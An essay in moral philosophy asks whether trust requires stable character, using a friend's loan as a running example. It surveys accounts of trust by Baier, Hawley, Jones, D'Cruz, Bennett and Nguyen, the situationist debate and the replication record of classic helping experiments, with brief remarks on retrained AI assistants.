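# Does Trust Depend on Stable Character? People Who Change, Unfamiliar Minds and Artificial Minds

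## What does it mean to say that trust rests on stable character?

People who trust someone leave something of value with that person, such as money or a secret, and count on them to look after it. People often explain their trust in a friend by saying that they know what the friend is like. This assumes that the friend has a settled character and that trust depends on it. Philosophers disagree about whether trust does depend on character. Some psychologists have doubted that human character is steady enough to support trust, and AI systems are a new kind of case because a developer can change a system's typical behaviour from one version to the next.

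An ordinary loan illustrates most of the difficulties. For years Maria lent her friend Daniel small sums, and he always paid her back. Before leaving to work abroad for two years, he borrowed another 500 euros and promised to repay it when he came home. He used to be patient and rather shy, but he has come home restless, blunt and quick to drop a plan. He has not mentioned the 500 euros, and he asks Maria to lend him 3,000 more until the spring. She has to decide whether to lend it, and she may also wonder whether he still owes her the 500 euros now that his temperament has changed.

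### Trust and reliance

Suppose Maria lends the money because Daniel's employer will deduct the repayments from his salary. She is then relying on getting it back. We rely on something or someone when we act on the expectation that they will behave in a certain way, as we do with chairs, the weather and each other's habits. This doesn't require thinking that they owe it to us. Trust is reliance that leaves us open to betrayal, because we also think the one we depend on owes us what we expect.

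In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance using the example of Immanuel Kant, whose daily routine was so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. Had Kant slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed in him, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. He was as steady as anyone could want, but his neighbours were only relying on him. Reliance can also outlast trust. Baier pointed out that after someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves, customers who keep buying there because they have nowhere else to go can still rely on other people's fear of the security guards.

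Richard Holton distinguished trust from mere reliance by the attitude of the person who trusts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, he held that to trust someone is to rely on them from a "participant stance", which means treating them as responsible for their actions and being ready to feel betrayed if they fail. Philosophers use the term "reactive attitudes" for responses such as resentment and gratitude, in which we hold someone answerable for what they do. Katherine Hawley objected that one can take this stance towards people without trusting them. Her partner might come to rely on her to cook every evening and regard her as a responsible adult, yet have no reason to feel betrayed if she doesn't cook one night, because he knows she never wanted dinner to be a matter of trust between them.

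The usual conditions for trust are fairly settled, whatever separates trust from reliance. The truster must be vulnerable to the other person, accept that vulnerability, and be able to count on the other's competence and willingness. If Maria asks to see Daniel's bank statements every week, she lowers her risk, but past some point she is no longer trusting him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives a starker example, in which someone trusts a friend to drive straight home and then secretly follows the car there.

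Many writers say that a person who trusts is optimistic about the other's competence and willingness, but they disagree about whether this optimism has to be a belief. Karen Jones argued in her early work that it does not, since one can trust a neighbour to return the garden tools without believing that she will. A standard example of trust that goes beyond what the truster believes is that of parents who lend the car to a teenager, half expecting the worst but hoping that the gesture will make him more responsible. Some philosophers regard this as an unusual form of trust.

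Trust also has limits. Baier treated it as a three-place relation, in which one person trusts another with some valued thing. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple acts in an untrustworthy way, even if she means well, because nobody trusted her with the décor. Maria would be trusting Daniel with 3,000 euros, and his new bluntness at dinner may be irrelevant to that. Paul Faulkner does not think the three-place relation is basic. He thinks plain trust in a person comes first, as when an infant trusts its mother with no particular task in mind. The remark "I know what she's like" fits this open-ended trust best, because someone who trusts a person in general has no specific tasks to check and must rely on what the person is like.

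Philosophers also disagree about what Maria is relying on when she counts on Daniel's willingness to repay her. Baier says it is his goodwill towards her. Critics reply that people trust strangers without presuming much goodwill, and that a confidence trickster counts on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. For Russell Hardin, Maria relies on Daniel's own interest in keeping the relationship going. For Hawley, she relies on him to meet a commitment, whatever his motive. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and Hawley eats the leftovers, she merely relies on him. But if they have got used to eating together and he has discussed tomorrow's menu with her, she can fairly feel betrayed when he brings nothing. Matthew Bennett, in *Demoralising Trust*, also defends a commitment view, but he holds that the commitment must be what moves the person to act, and that it may be to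 a value, a project or other people. These views differ on what must last until the spring. If Baier is right, it is Daniel's feeling for Maria. If Hardin is right, it is his stake in the friendship, which he could have without feeling any warmth towards her. If Hawley is right, Daniel need only have undertaken to repay her and then do so.

A trustworthy person is competent to do what they are trusted to do and committed to doing it. Philosophers also differ over how much trustworthiness depends on character. Nancy Nyquist Potter treats full trustworthiness as a virtue, and describes the trustworthy as people others can count on "as a matter of the sort of person he or she is". On that view, stable character is part of what trustworthiness means. Jones requires less. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, the trustworthy person is competent and responds directly to the fact that someone is counting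 on them. To count on someone is to build into one's plans an expectation that will leave one worse off if it proves false. Jones denies that trustworthiness in this sense is a virtue, because two people may count on the same man for incompatible things. He then has to fail one of them, and if trustworthiness were a virtue, he would have a duty to display a vice, which nobody can have. Potter could answer that he merely disappoints one of them and remains trustworthy as a person. The dispute is partly about words, but it affects the case of Daniel. On Jones's account, he could have changed in nearly every respect and still be trustworthy about the loan, provided that Maria's dependence on him still gives him a reason to act.

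### Character, stability and identity

Daniel's personality has plainly changed. Personality is a mind's typical patterns of thought, feeling and behaviour, whether or not they matter morally. Character is the part of personality that affects how others are treated, such as honesty, loyalty and care. Shyness is not part of character, so losing it is no evidence about whether Daniel will repay a debt. A habit of dropping plans is harder to classify, because a man who drops plans may also miss repayments. Maria has to guess whether Daniel's character has changed along with the rest of his personality.

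John Doris distinguishes character traits from other personality traits a little differently in *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his book *Lack of Character* (2002). He thinks that a character trait involves a value the person holds. An honest person values forthrightness, whereas an introvert may dislike her own retiring ways. He argues that we ascribe both kinds of trait to others on the evidence of their conduct. To say that someone has a trait is to say that the person will show the relevant behaviour, in conditions that call for it, with a probability markedly above chance. Doris admits that "markedly above chance" is imprecise, and holds that no single threshold would suit every trait. Loyalty may require a nearly perfect record, while compassion may require only that a person takes up a fair share of the chances to help.

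This regularity can take two forms. Stability is behaving the same way when similar situations recur, and consistency is showing the same trait across different kinds of situation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), a person whose temperance is stable eats moderately at restaurants month after month. If her temperance is also consistent, she is moderate at home, with drink and in her sexual life as well. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Lack of Character* notes that on Doris's definitions, consistency implies stability but not the reverse. A pupil who tells her friends the truth but regularly lies to her parents and teachers, an example from the article *Moral character*, is stable but not consistent. Most people would hesitate to call her honest, but a friend could safely take her word.

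Maria may therefore need less than she thinks. If the new loan is the same kind of situation as the old ones, stability is enough, and Daniel's conduct at work or in love doesn't matter. But the situation may be different, because the earlier loans were small and Daniel was living nearby with a regular wage. Doris also cautions that we learn little about a person from good behaviour where nearly everyone would behave well, and more from good behaviour where it is difficult. Twenty repayments of 50 euros when Daniel had money in the bank are weak grounds for predicting whether he will repay 3,000 euros when he has none, even if he had not changed while he was away.

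A change in one trait may also be poor evidence of a change in another. Doris argues against the view that good traits tend to come with other good traits, and bad with bad. Someone who holds that view will take Daniel's new coldness as evidence that he has also become dishonest. If Doris is right that traits are more independent than this, a blunt Daniel may be as likely to repay the money as a gentle one.

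All of this concerns how similar Daniel is to his former self, which is a separate question from whether he is the same man. Numerical identity means being the same individual, however much that individual has changed. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) gives the example of a woman of fifty whom we may judge without hesitation to be the same person as a certain ten-year-old, despite all their differences. The philosophical problem is what makes them the same person, not how anyone could find out. Similarity does not settle it. Suppose Daniel had a twin with exactly the patient, shy manner that Daniel has lost. The twin would resemble the man who borrowed the 500 euros more closely than Daniel now does, but he would not owe Maria the money, because he is not the man who borrowed it.

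### Three claims in one

The idea that trust rests on stable character contains three claims, any of which can be true while the others are false. The prediction claim is that others can predict what a person will do only if that person's character is stable. The trust claim is that others can trust a person, rather than merely rely on them, only if the person's character is stable. The answerability claim is that a commitment can bind a person, and others can hold them answerable for keeping it, only if the person's character is stable. A commitment here is a promise, agreement or standing undertaking that gives others a claim on one's later conduct.

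The prediction claim is too strong if it means that character is the only basis for a prediction. The salary deduction lets Maria predict repayment whatever Daniel's character is now. Jones mentions share traders, who each act on a guess about what the rest will do. They can do this without knowing whether the others are kind. The claim is more plausible where outside pressures don't settle what a person will do. If Daniel is paid in cash and could move abroad again in March, Maria has little besides his character to base a prediction on.

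Even if prediction did require stable character, the claim that trust does would need its own argument, because Kant's neighbours could predict him without trusting him. The obvious evidence against this claim is that people trust strangers. Baier's examples include asking the way in a foreign city, falling asleep on a train among other passengers, and laying down arms under a white flag in front of an enemy. In each case, the truster does not know what the other person is like. A defender can answer that the truster still presumes the stranger's character includes common decency. This answer leaves the defender with a weaker claim, because the decency has to last only as long as, say, a train journey, and the truster has not observed it.

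For the answerability claim, which concerns the 500 euros, numerical identity seems to matter more than character. It seems that we may hold someone responsible for a past action only if they are the person who performed it, a common view stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on personal identity and ethics (2008). This condition is necessary, but responsibility may also require something else, such as memory of the act. Still, on the face of it, Daniel borrowed the money and promised to repay it, and a new temperament does not cancel a debt. Hawley's account of distrust also suggests this. She argues that to distrust someone is to believe that they have a commitment and yet not to rely on them to meet it. If Maria distrusts Daniel over the 500 euros, she already takes him to be bound, so a person can be bound without being trusted. The most serious doubt comes from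 Derek Parfit, who called a stage of life only weakly connected to an earlier one a "later self" and asked whether the earlier self's promises still bind it.

### Unfamiliar minds and changing minds

People say "I don't know what he's like" both of a newcomer with strange habits and of an old friend who has changed. The newcomer's mind may be very different from ours but steady, while the friend's may be of a familiar kind but change faster than others can keep up with.

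A human example of the steady but different mind would be a nun in a strict order who owns nothing, will not tell even a polite lie, and gives away whatever she is given. A shopkeeper in the same town might find her motives baffling. But after a year he could predict her better than he predicts his own brother, and he would know that she would tell him the truth and that she would give away 3,000 euros if he left it with her. An artificial example would be a purchasing agent, an AI system that buys supplies for a firm, which has no friendships to protect and, in the same circumstances, always takes the offer that a fixed formula scores highest.

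Phineas Gage, whose story Shoemaker and Tobia retell in *Personal Identity*, is a well-known human example of a changing mind. He was leading a crew blasting rock for a railway in Vermont in 1848 when an explosion drove an iron rod through his face and out of the top of his skull. He survived, and after a long recovery he struck many people as a different man from the quiet, hard-working one they had known. Gage changed once, but we can imagine an AI assistant that changes repeatedly because its developer retrains it every few weeks, shifting its manner and priorities each time while it keeps its name and users.

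Patience helps with the nun and the purchasing agent, because every observation adds to a record that stays valid. Mistakes come early, when people fill gaps in that record by asking what they would do in the other's place. But a long record of the retrained assistant's behavior may be less useful than last week's, and what people learned about Gage in the years before his accident could mislead those who knew him best.

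A good record also doesn't turn reliance into trust. Jones observes that dogs can anticipate one another, whereas considering that someone is counting on you requires understanding what that person believes and expects. The purchasing agent might be entirely predictable and still lack this understanding. The firm could then rely on it, but would have no more reason to feel betrayed by it than Kant's neighbours had to feel betrayed by him. This doesn't rule out trusting artificial agents in general. Jones wrote in 1996 that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", though the non-human agents she had in mind included firms and government bodies. Gage presumably still understood what it meant for someone to count on him, but his acquaintances could no longer tell how much that would matter to him.

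Rapid change also affects the answerability claim in a way that strangeness alone does not. If the nun made a promise last year, she is still the person who has to keep it, however odd her reasons. Gage, too, was by ordinary standards the same individual before and after the explosion, so a creditor knew whom to ask. But it is unclear whether retraining the assistant alters one individual or replaces it with another, so a user who held it to a promise made before the last update might be addressing something that never made that promise.

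## Does trusting someone require believing that they have a stable character?

Situationists hold that situations explain much of our conduct and that broad, consistent character traits are rare. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Moral Consequence of Consistency*, Jason D'Cruz (2015) concluded that a convinced situationist could rely on other people but could no longer trust them. If he is right, Maria must believe something fairly demanding about Daniel's character before she can trust him with 3,000 euros.

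### What situationists deny

The situationists D'Cruz has in mind are the philosophers John Doris, Gilbert Harman and Maria Merritt. They think we explain people's behaviour too much by their inner traits and too little by their circumstances, including circumstances they don't notice or would dismiss as irrelevant. On this view, if someone has behaved honestly all week, it is probably because their circumstances made honesty easy. Harman traces our belief in consistent traits to the fundamental attribution error, a bias towards explaining behaviour by personality. Merritt thinks people can behave well quite steadily, but only while those around them expect and support it.

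Doris accepts that people's conduct can be stable within a narrow range of conditions. He calls these dispositions "local traits", such as courage when sailing in rough weather with one's friends. But he denies that we can count on the brave sailor to be brave elsewhere. The evidence comes from experiments in which small changes, such as finding a coin, made a large difference to whether people helped a stranger. D'Cruz doubts that the evidence supports such a sweeping conclusion, but he grants the conclusion for the sake of argument because he wants to know what it would be like to live by it.

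Doris says that, on this view, you should decline a dinner invitation from a flirtatious colleague. You may sincerely value fidelity but have reason to doubt that you will act on it after some wine by candlelight.

### From doubt to hedging

D'Cruz describes this advice as a hedge. To hedge is to give something up now to limit a possible loss later, as when a farmer sells a crop in advance in case prices fall. We hedge against people when we doubt their consistency. In one of D'Cruz's examples, Carmen would like Josephine's advice about a job offer, but she isn't sure that Josephine stays discreet after a few glasses of wine. She asks another friend instead, although she values his opinion less. A situationist has the same reason to be cautious about everyone. She can't predict which small circumstance will make someone fail, so she will want a Plan B whenever much is at stake.

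D'Cruz next argues that hedging of this kind is incompatible with trust. Ingrid has promised her dinner guests macaroons, and Seth has promised her not to eat the last few. On the way home she buys ice cream in case Seth has eaten them. D'Cruz takes this as a good indication that she doesn't trust him. She must doubt either his willpower or how much he cares about keeping his word, and trust normally involves optimism about both. If Ingrid is a situationist, she thinks that people in general lack a reliable disposition to resist temptation as circumstances change, so getting to know Seth better would not reassure her much.

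Her reactive attitudes would change as well. If Seth ate the macaroons, she might be disappointed, but she could hardly feel betrayed, because she never expected him to resist them under every odd pressure. She would see him as someone to manage or avoid, which D'Cruz, borrowing P. F. Strawson's phrase, calls the "objective attitude." She would not feel grateful if Seth left the macaroons alone after a wretched day, because she would credit his circumstances and not his effort. She could still rely on him, perhaps successfully, but much as she relies on the refrigerator.

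Doris believed that situationists could keep most of these attitudes by judging the motives behind single acts rather than character. We can call an act courageous without supposing that the person is usually brave. D'Cruz answers that trustworthiness is different, because a person can be trustworthy even if nobody ever calls on her, and it makes no sense to call one isolated act trustworthy. He seems right about the word "trustworthy", but this does not fully answer Doris, because D'Cruz himself accepts that we can call an act a betrayal without saying anything about the betrayer's long-standing traits. Ingrid could therefore blame Seth for breaking this promise, given what he did and why he did it, but it is harder to see how she could trust him at the next dinner party.

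### Trust limited to narrow situations

Ingrid might rely on Seth's record instead. He has always helped when she needed it with entertaining, and situationists allow that such narrow patterns can be stable. D'Cruz calls the resulting attitude "s-trust" (situationist trust). To s-trust someone is to count on them only in a very narrow range of situations, and even a morally insignificant change in the situation removes the grounds for it.

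D'Cruz agrees that trust is often limited to a particular domain. A colleague who is always on time for department meetings may be late when it is his turn to drive your children to day care, so it would be rash to infer one kind of punctuality from the other. D'Cruz objects to s-trust because nobody knows where its limits are. Seth might fail because of his blood sugar that afternoon, or because one of the guests reminds him of his mother, and neither he nor Ingrid could list all such factors beforehand. You can sensibly trust a friend's discretion except when he has been drinking, but it makes little sense to say that you trust him except when any of many factors that neither of you could name is present.

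D'Cruz's other objection uses the case of a babysitter. Suppose the parents think she would neglect their child if her friends came to the house, but her friends live far away and are very unlikely to come. The parents can predict that the evening will go well, but D'Cruz says they don't really trust her. He compares the visit with an aneurysm, which may be just as unlikely. The parents would have no cause for indignation if an aneurysm stopped her from looking after the child, but they would be indignant if she neglected the child because her friends were there, since that would show how little she cared. To trust her, they must expect her to look after the child even if things change, unless the change would excuse her.

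The complaint about unknown limits depends on how often trivial factors disrupt people's conduct. If they seldom do, Ingrid can ignore them. A situationist could also say that local traits are broader than Doris suggests, so that people can learn where those traits end. D'Cruz replies that this would give up most of what is distinctive about situationism. That may be so, but it leaves room for a moderate view that is compatible with trust, on which people are less consistent than we suppose but still reliable in kinds of situation we can recognise.

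The babysitter objection doesn't depend on frequencies, but it would rule out too much trust if the parents had to expect her to resist every pressure that wouldn't excuse her. Most people would probably do something shabby for a large enough bribe, and parents who admit this about their babysitter can surely still trust her. D'Cruz elsewhere asks only that we hold people to what we trust them to do "across a wide range of situations", which is more plausible. The limits of that range are vague, but it includes ordinary temptations that any babysitter should withstand, such as a visit from friends, and excludes a million-euro bribe.

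### Promising in good faith

A situationist has to apply her theory to herself. Rachel Cohon and Jason D'Cruz argue in *Promises and Consistency* (2017) that anyone who thinks human beings in general lack behavioural consistency cannot make a promise in good faith. In his article on trust, D'Cruz similarly says that it is irresponsible to invite others to rely on you if you don't think you can carry that responsibility. So if Daniel became a situationist while abroad, he could not honestly promise to repay Maria by the spring, even if he fully intended to.

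He might promise to try. D'Cruz and Justin Kalef (2015), in *Promising to Try*, defend such promises against Berislav Marušić, who thinks them defective. Marušić argues that if trying requires us to resist temptation, promising to try is as risky as an ordinary promise, and if it doesn't, we have committed ourselves to too little. D'Cruz and Kalef reply that promising to try is often the responsible thing to do. A friend with an unreliable car should promise only to try to meet your train, so that you know to make other plans. An Olympic luger can't promise her daughter a gold medal, but she can promise to try without being any less committed. A piano student whose teacher demands three hours of practice every day may promise to try because she has other things in her life and limited willpower. But they think a car salesman who takes your deposit and says he will "try" to hold the car until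 Monday is being dishonest, because he could easily hold it if he chose.

Daniel could therefore be a situationist and honestly promise to try to repay the loan. But D'Cruz and Kalef say that promising to try does not ordinarily invite much reliance. Maria would be wise to take it as a warning that she may not get her money back. If everyone promised only to try, people could be honest with one another and still lack the assurance they want from a promise.

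Daniel may be able to promise outright. D'Cruz and Kalef discuss a woman who considers promising to wait for a lover who is going to war, although people often break such promises. They think she may promise responsibly if she has a good reason to think that her case is different, or a better plan than the ones that usually fail. If Daniel set up a bank transfer for the day after each payday, he would have grounds for promising repayment that don't depend on his mood in March or on any belief that people are consistent. This looks like an exception to Cohon and D'Cruz's claim, but a narrow one, because most promises, such as a promise to be patient with a sick parent, can't be kept automatically.

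### Do precautions always show distrust?

The friend with the unreliable car also makes it harder to infer distrust from hedging. If he promises only to try to meet your train and you book a taxi, you have taken him at his word and are guarding against trouble with the car. Ingrid, too, might have bought ice cream because refrigerators break down. A precaution shows distrust only if it guards against the other person's lack of competence or commitment.

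Taking a precaution may not be a sign of distrust. Suppose the treasurer of a charity requires two signatures on every cheque, including her own. She might lend a fellow trustee her savings without any paperwork, but the charity's money belongs to other people, and she applies the rule to everyone. She can guard against theft this way without judging any particular trustee. People may also take precautions because the stakes are high. Trust does not require certainty, so Maria could trust Daniel and still keep back enough money to pay her own rent. Checking his bank statements every week, however, would suggest that she did not trust him.

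These cases don't refute D'Cruz's argument, because the situationist's precautions do express doubt about whether other people will prove reliable. He adds that such caution can cause the failures it guards against. A trustworthy person is motivated partly by the thought that someone is counting on her, and this thought motivates her less if she knows that the other person always has a backup plan.

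### Stable character or a stable capacity?

D'Cruz sometimes says that to trust Seth, Ingrid must believe he has a reliable disposition to resist temptation. He concludes more generally that trust requires believing that people have the capacity for robust dispositions. This is a weaker requirement, because someone can have a capacity they have not yet developed, or one they fail to use on a bad day.

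Even the stronger requirement is narrower than it sounds. The babysitter has to look after the child when her friends visit, when she is tired and when the child is being impossible. These are different kinds of situation, so the parents need more from her than stability, but they all arise during one evening's babysitting. The parents can trust her with the child even if she cheats in her exams or was a very different person a year ago. They need her to be able to keep in mind what she has taken on and act on it as circumstances change. Maria needs the same from Daniel until the spring.

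Someone who thinks that trust needs stable character could reply that the ability to honour commitments is part of character, since it affects how a person treats others. That is a fair point, so their view is not simply false. But this ability is a small part of character, and a person could keep it while much of the rest changed.

Narrowing the requirement does not refute situationism. If a trivial circumstance can stop someone from helping a stranger, it might also stop her from keeping a promise. The helping experiments that D'Cruz lists don't show whether it would, because the passers-by in them had promised the stranger nothing. Philip Pettit has suggested that being trusted makes people more reliable, because they want the good opinion of those who trust them. D'Cruz objects that we wouldn't owe gratitude to someone who did what we trusted them to do only for that reason. He may be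 right, but such a person would still be more consistent than situationists expect.

### What commitment accounts require

Some philosophers base trust on something other than character. On Hawley's account, the trusted person's commitment must last, along with their ability and readiness to act on it. In *Demoralising Trust*, Bennett calls this a "normative commitment". It is not a psychological state, and Bennett points out that it can apply to people who no longer want to fulfil it or who never realised they had undertaken it.

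Bennett thinks that Hawley's account of trust requires too little because it leaves out motives. He imagines that Charlie agrees to have dinner with him on Thursday, forgets, and then accepts an invitation from David that happens to be for the same dinner. Charlie will do what she agreed to do, but that is no evidence that she is trustworthy. The motive Bennett adds is often a "psychological commitment", an attachment to something the person values and so has reason to act on. For example, you trust a fellow conference organiser if you count on him to work hard because he cares about running a good conference, but if you count on him because he is a workaholic, you are relying on an addiction.

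A commitment of this kind can be narrow and need not be moral. Two teachers may trust each other to keep standards high, one because she cares about her students and the other because he wants an educated citizenry, even if they disagree about most political questions. Only that shared commitment has to last, whereas friendship requires much more to stay the same. In Bennett's main example, Andrea comes back from a year abroad to find that her close friend Ben has new tastes and new friends and no longer laughs at her jokes. He treats her kindly, but the friendship fades. Bennett argues that Ben has disappointed her trust without wronging her, because she trusted him to go on caring about their friendship and he has stopped. Bennett adds that trust in close relationships probably involves judging how likely the other person's interests, desires and personality are to change.

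So Bennett asks less of people's moral character but ends up requiring a fairly stable personality in friends. Trusting someone to repay a loan requires less than that, because if Daniel repays Maria purely because he promised, she may have lost a friend, but he has still repaid the money as she trusted him to.

### What responsiveness requires

Jones says in *From Trust to Trustworthiness* that a trustworthy person must treat being counted on as a compelling reason to act, one that can be outweighed, but not easily. The person must stay competent and keep giving your dependence that weight, but their motives for doing that can change. A friend may respond out of affection and a doctor out of conscientiousness.

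Jones doesn't think every motive can make someone trustworthy. Someone who is afraid of you may keep careful track of what you expect, but he is really tracking the danger of punishment, and he will stop when the danger passes. She makes a similar point about self-interest with an episode from *The Brothers Karamazov* that Russell Hardin had used. The merchant Trifonov and an army officer both profit from putting army funds to private use. Trifonov behaves just as a trustworthy partner would while the arrangement lasts, but when the officer's posting ends, he refuses to return the money and denies that they ever had an arrangement.

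Jones worries less than D'Cruz about trustworthiness that depends on help from the situation. She thinks that ordinary people are "almost trustworthy" in a great many matters, and that removing a conflict of interest may be enough to make them trustworthy. The babysitter still isn't trustworthy, because a reason that is outweighed whenever friends visit is not compelling. But Jones's view suggests that Merritt's point about social support doesn't threaten trust itself. If Daniel's friends take debts seriously, and this helps him take Maria's dependence on him seriously, he still acts because she is counting on him.

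Bennett doubts that responsiveness is enough to explain trust. A man who has missed work without excuse might tell a soft-hearted colleague that he will lose his job unless she covers for him. He is counting on her to respond to his dependence, but he is exploiting her, and it would be odd to say that he trusts her. This objection to defining trust by responsiveness doesn't show that trust needs a more stable character than Jones requires.

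### Trust that aims to change someone

The parents who lend their teenager the car have what H. J. N. Horsburgh called "therapeutic trust". They want their son's character to change, so he only needs to have, and keep, the ability to respond to being trusted. According to Jones, this can work because when people treat us as competent and responsive, we may start to act like the people they take us to be.

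Parents might trust their teenage son with the car in the hope of making him reliable. This kind of trust, called therapeutic trust, is a clear counterexample to the view that we can trust only people whose character we already believe to be stable. D'Cruz, who takes the example from Victoria McGeer, thinks his argument still applies because the parents believe their son ought to take care of the car and will feel betrayed if he doesn't. He concedes that it is debatable whether betrayal is the right response. The weaker version of his argument does seem to apply, since parents can't sensibly hope to make their son reliable if they believe that nobody can be.

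Bennett argues that trusting someone can help to make them trustworthy, but that this depends on values they already have. In his example, two armed strangers meet in a lawless place, and one puts down his gun to show that he trusts the other to do the same. His gesture may give the other man a new reason to disarm. But it is only a gamble unless the first man is confident that the other's values will lead him to see it as a reason to disarm.

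### Trust without questioning

C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a form of trust that does not require what we trust to have a character. We trust something in this sense when we rely on it and have stopped asking whether it will do its job. We are disposed to accept that it will and to turn aside doubts, though strong enough reasons can still overcome this. An experienced climber trusts her rope in this way, and most of us trust the ground and our own memory. The only thing about them that has to stay constant is that they keep working.

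Nguyen uses a car accident to illustrate the difference between this attitude and a belief. After another driver lost control and hit him head-on, he thought no worse of drivers in general and relied on them as much as before, but he could no longer put them out of his mind. He had lost his trust in them, although his opinion of other people's goodwill had not changed.

Nguyen thinks we can feel betrayed by an object such as a rope if we had made it part of our own functioning and it fails, much as people feel betrayed when their memory starts to fail. He doesn't claim that ropes deserve moral criticism, and he presents this as one form of trust alongside the kind we have in people. If trust means holding the other to what we depend on them for, a climber relies on her rope but doesn't trust it, however little she worries about it. Richard Holton uses climbing to show what is special about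 trusting a person. A beginner may think her partner's hand and the rope are equally safe, but taking the hand moves her relationship with her partner forward a little.

Nguyen's account also suggests how a situationist could trust people. He imagines a memory researcher, Esi, who has general doubts about human memory, including her own, but never questions her recollection of what she had for breakfast. A situationist parent might likewise doubt human consistency in her work but leave her child with a babysitter without questioning the babysitter's reliability. D'Cruz considers a similar proposal, that situationists could keep their theory out of their personal relationships. He objects that this would mean believing something despite the evidence, which is worse than believing it on incomplete evidence, and that it would be irresponsible when others could suffer for it. The parent probably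 can trust the babysitter, as Nguyen's account suggests, but D'Cruz's objection concerns whether she ought to. If the child came to harm, she would find it hard to explain why she had ignored her own view of human nature.

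## How stable is human character, and how much stability does prediction need?

The situationist parent has good reason to worry about the babysitter only if people are as inconsistent as situationists believe. That belief rests largely on experiments from the 1960s and 1970s, in which psychologists changed one feature of a situation and counted how many people behaved well. Later work has cast doubt on some of those results. Research that follows people through their ordinary days also suggests that a person's behaviour can vary a great deal from hour to hour while their average behaviour hardly changes.

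### The situationist experiments

In the best-known experiment, in 1972, the psychologists Isen and Levin arranged for some people to find a dime in the return slot of a public telephone. A woman then dropped some papers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 88% of the people who had found a dime helped her pick them up, compared with 4% of those who hadn't. If those figures are right, knowing whether a caller had found a dime would be a far better guide to whether they would help than knowing the caller personally.

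Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, modelled their experiment on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite walk past a man whom robbers have left half dead, and a Samaritan, a religious outcast, stops to help. They recruited students at Princeton Theological Seminary and used questionnaires to measure their type of religiosity. Later they asked each student to walk to the building next door and record a short talk. About half were to speak on the parable and the rest on jobs that suit seminary graduates. An assistant told some students that they were already late, others that they should go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. In an alley on the way, an accomplice sat slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed. He coughed twice and groaned as the student went by.

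Of the 40 students, 16 offered help, even if they only mentioned the man to someone in the next building. The rate was 63% among those with time to spare, 45% in the middle group and 10% among those in a hurry. Several times, a student on his way to talk about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man. The questionnaires did not predict who would help, but they did predict how the 16 helpers would go about it. Students with strongly orthodox beliefs tended to press their help on the man whatever he said, while students who treated religion as a continuing search were more tentative and listened to him. Darley and Batson suggested that the situation is likely to control instant decisions, such as whether to stop, and that personality has more influence on slower ones. If so, personality may matter more to whether someone repays a loan by the spring.

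Other experiments seemed to show the same thing. In one, 70% of people who heard a bookshelf crash and a woman scream in the next room went to help if they were alone, but only 7% did if they were sitting with a stranger who took no notice. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, 65% of participants obeyed instructions to give an innocent person electric shocks they believed were lethal. When two authority figures contradicted each other, participants stopped almost at once. Situationists are more interested in how easily people's behaviour changed than in how badly they behaved.

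These experiments mostly concern kindness to strangers, but Maria needs to know about honesty. An older finding is more relevant to her question. According to Darley and Batson, Hartshorne and May reported in 1928 that someone who resisted temptation in one situation was not particularly likely to resist it in the next.

### How the experiments have held up

The dime experiment now looks doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions replication problems, and failures came early. *Feeling Good and Helping* (1973) describes two field studies in which an unearned reward made no apparent difference to whether people then helped someone unconnected with it. In a follow-up by Levin and Isen, people who had found a dime could post a letter that someone seemed to have lost. Weyant and Clark repeated this study in 1976 and found that the dime did not make people more likely to post the letter, according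 to *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, a page in FORRT's online atlas of replications. Many other studies support the original result by finding that a good mood makes people more helpful. But Alfano, in *A plague on both your houses*, warns that much of the older literature on helping comes from studies with as few as 20 people in each group, and he suspects that some researchers adjusted their analyses or hypotheses after seeing the data.

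Less is known about how well the hurry experiment replicates. FORRT's *Studies published in the 1970s*, a list of 64 studies in the same atlas, includes neither it nor the original dime experiment, though the list is far from complete. The published percentages imply that only ten students were in a hurry, so the 10% who helped were one person, and two more would have made it 30%. The study was also too small to settle whether the topic of the talk mattered. Of the students who were going to speak about the parable, 53% helped, against 29% of the others. That difference was not statistically significant, but a sample of 40 could easily miss a real effect of that size.

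Even if the effect of hurry is real, it is less troubling than it first seems, because being late is a reason to keep walking, though a poor one. Alfano argues that the findings that most threaten the idea of character are those in which people respond to something that is no reason at all. Typically, a subtle reminder of physical coldness supposedly makes people act coldly towards others. These findings have also replicated worst, and the large Many Labs collaborations between laboratories have undermined confidence in a wide range of them. Someone who gives in to temptation or pressure is at least responding to considerations that other people can recognise and allow for.

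The hurried students also had someone counting on them, because the experimenter had asked them to be somewhere quickly. Darley and Batson thought that "conflict, rather than callousness" could explain why some of them didn't stop. A student who walked past the stranger was still keeping his appointment. This suggests that Maria should find out who else Daniel owes money to. Conflict doesn't explain every case, though, because some students said afterwards that in their hurry they hadn't seen the scene in the alley as one that called for a moral decision. A person can be unreliable because he fails to notice that someone needs him, without ever considering whether to help.

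Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. In a study described by the Stanford Encyclopedia, Philpot and colleagues watched 219 security-camera recordings of aggression in public places in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander stepped in in about 91% of them, which is far more encouraging than the result of the bookshelf experiment. But on average, fewer than four of about 16 bystanders intervened, so any particular bystander was unlikely to help even though somebody probably would.

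Situations clearly matter. Alfano reports that eight broad features of situations account for between 24% and 74% of the variation in people's behaviour, while personality traits account for between 3% and 18%. The eight include whether there is a job to be done, whether deception is possible and whether a potential romantic partner is present. All eight give people reasons to act, so Alfano thinks the figures are compatible with the traditional picture of character. A reader might still conclude from them that knowing what Daniel is like is almost useless.

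### Variable moments and steady averages

A trait can account for very little of what people do at any one moment and still predict a great deal about how they behave over a month. The psychologist William Fleeson has studied this with experience sampling, a method in which participants repeatedly report on their behavior during their daily lives. Over a week, even very extraverted people sometimes behave like extreme introverts, but their average level of extraversion is high and remains stable over time.

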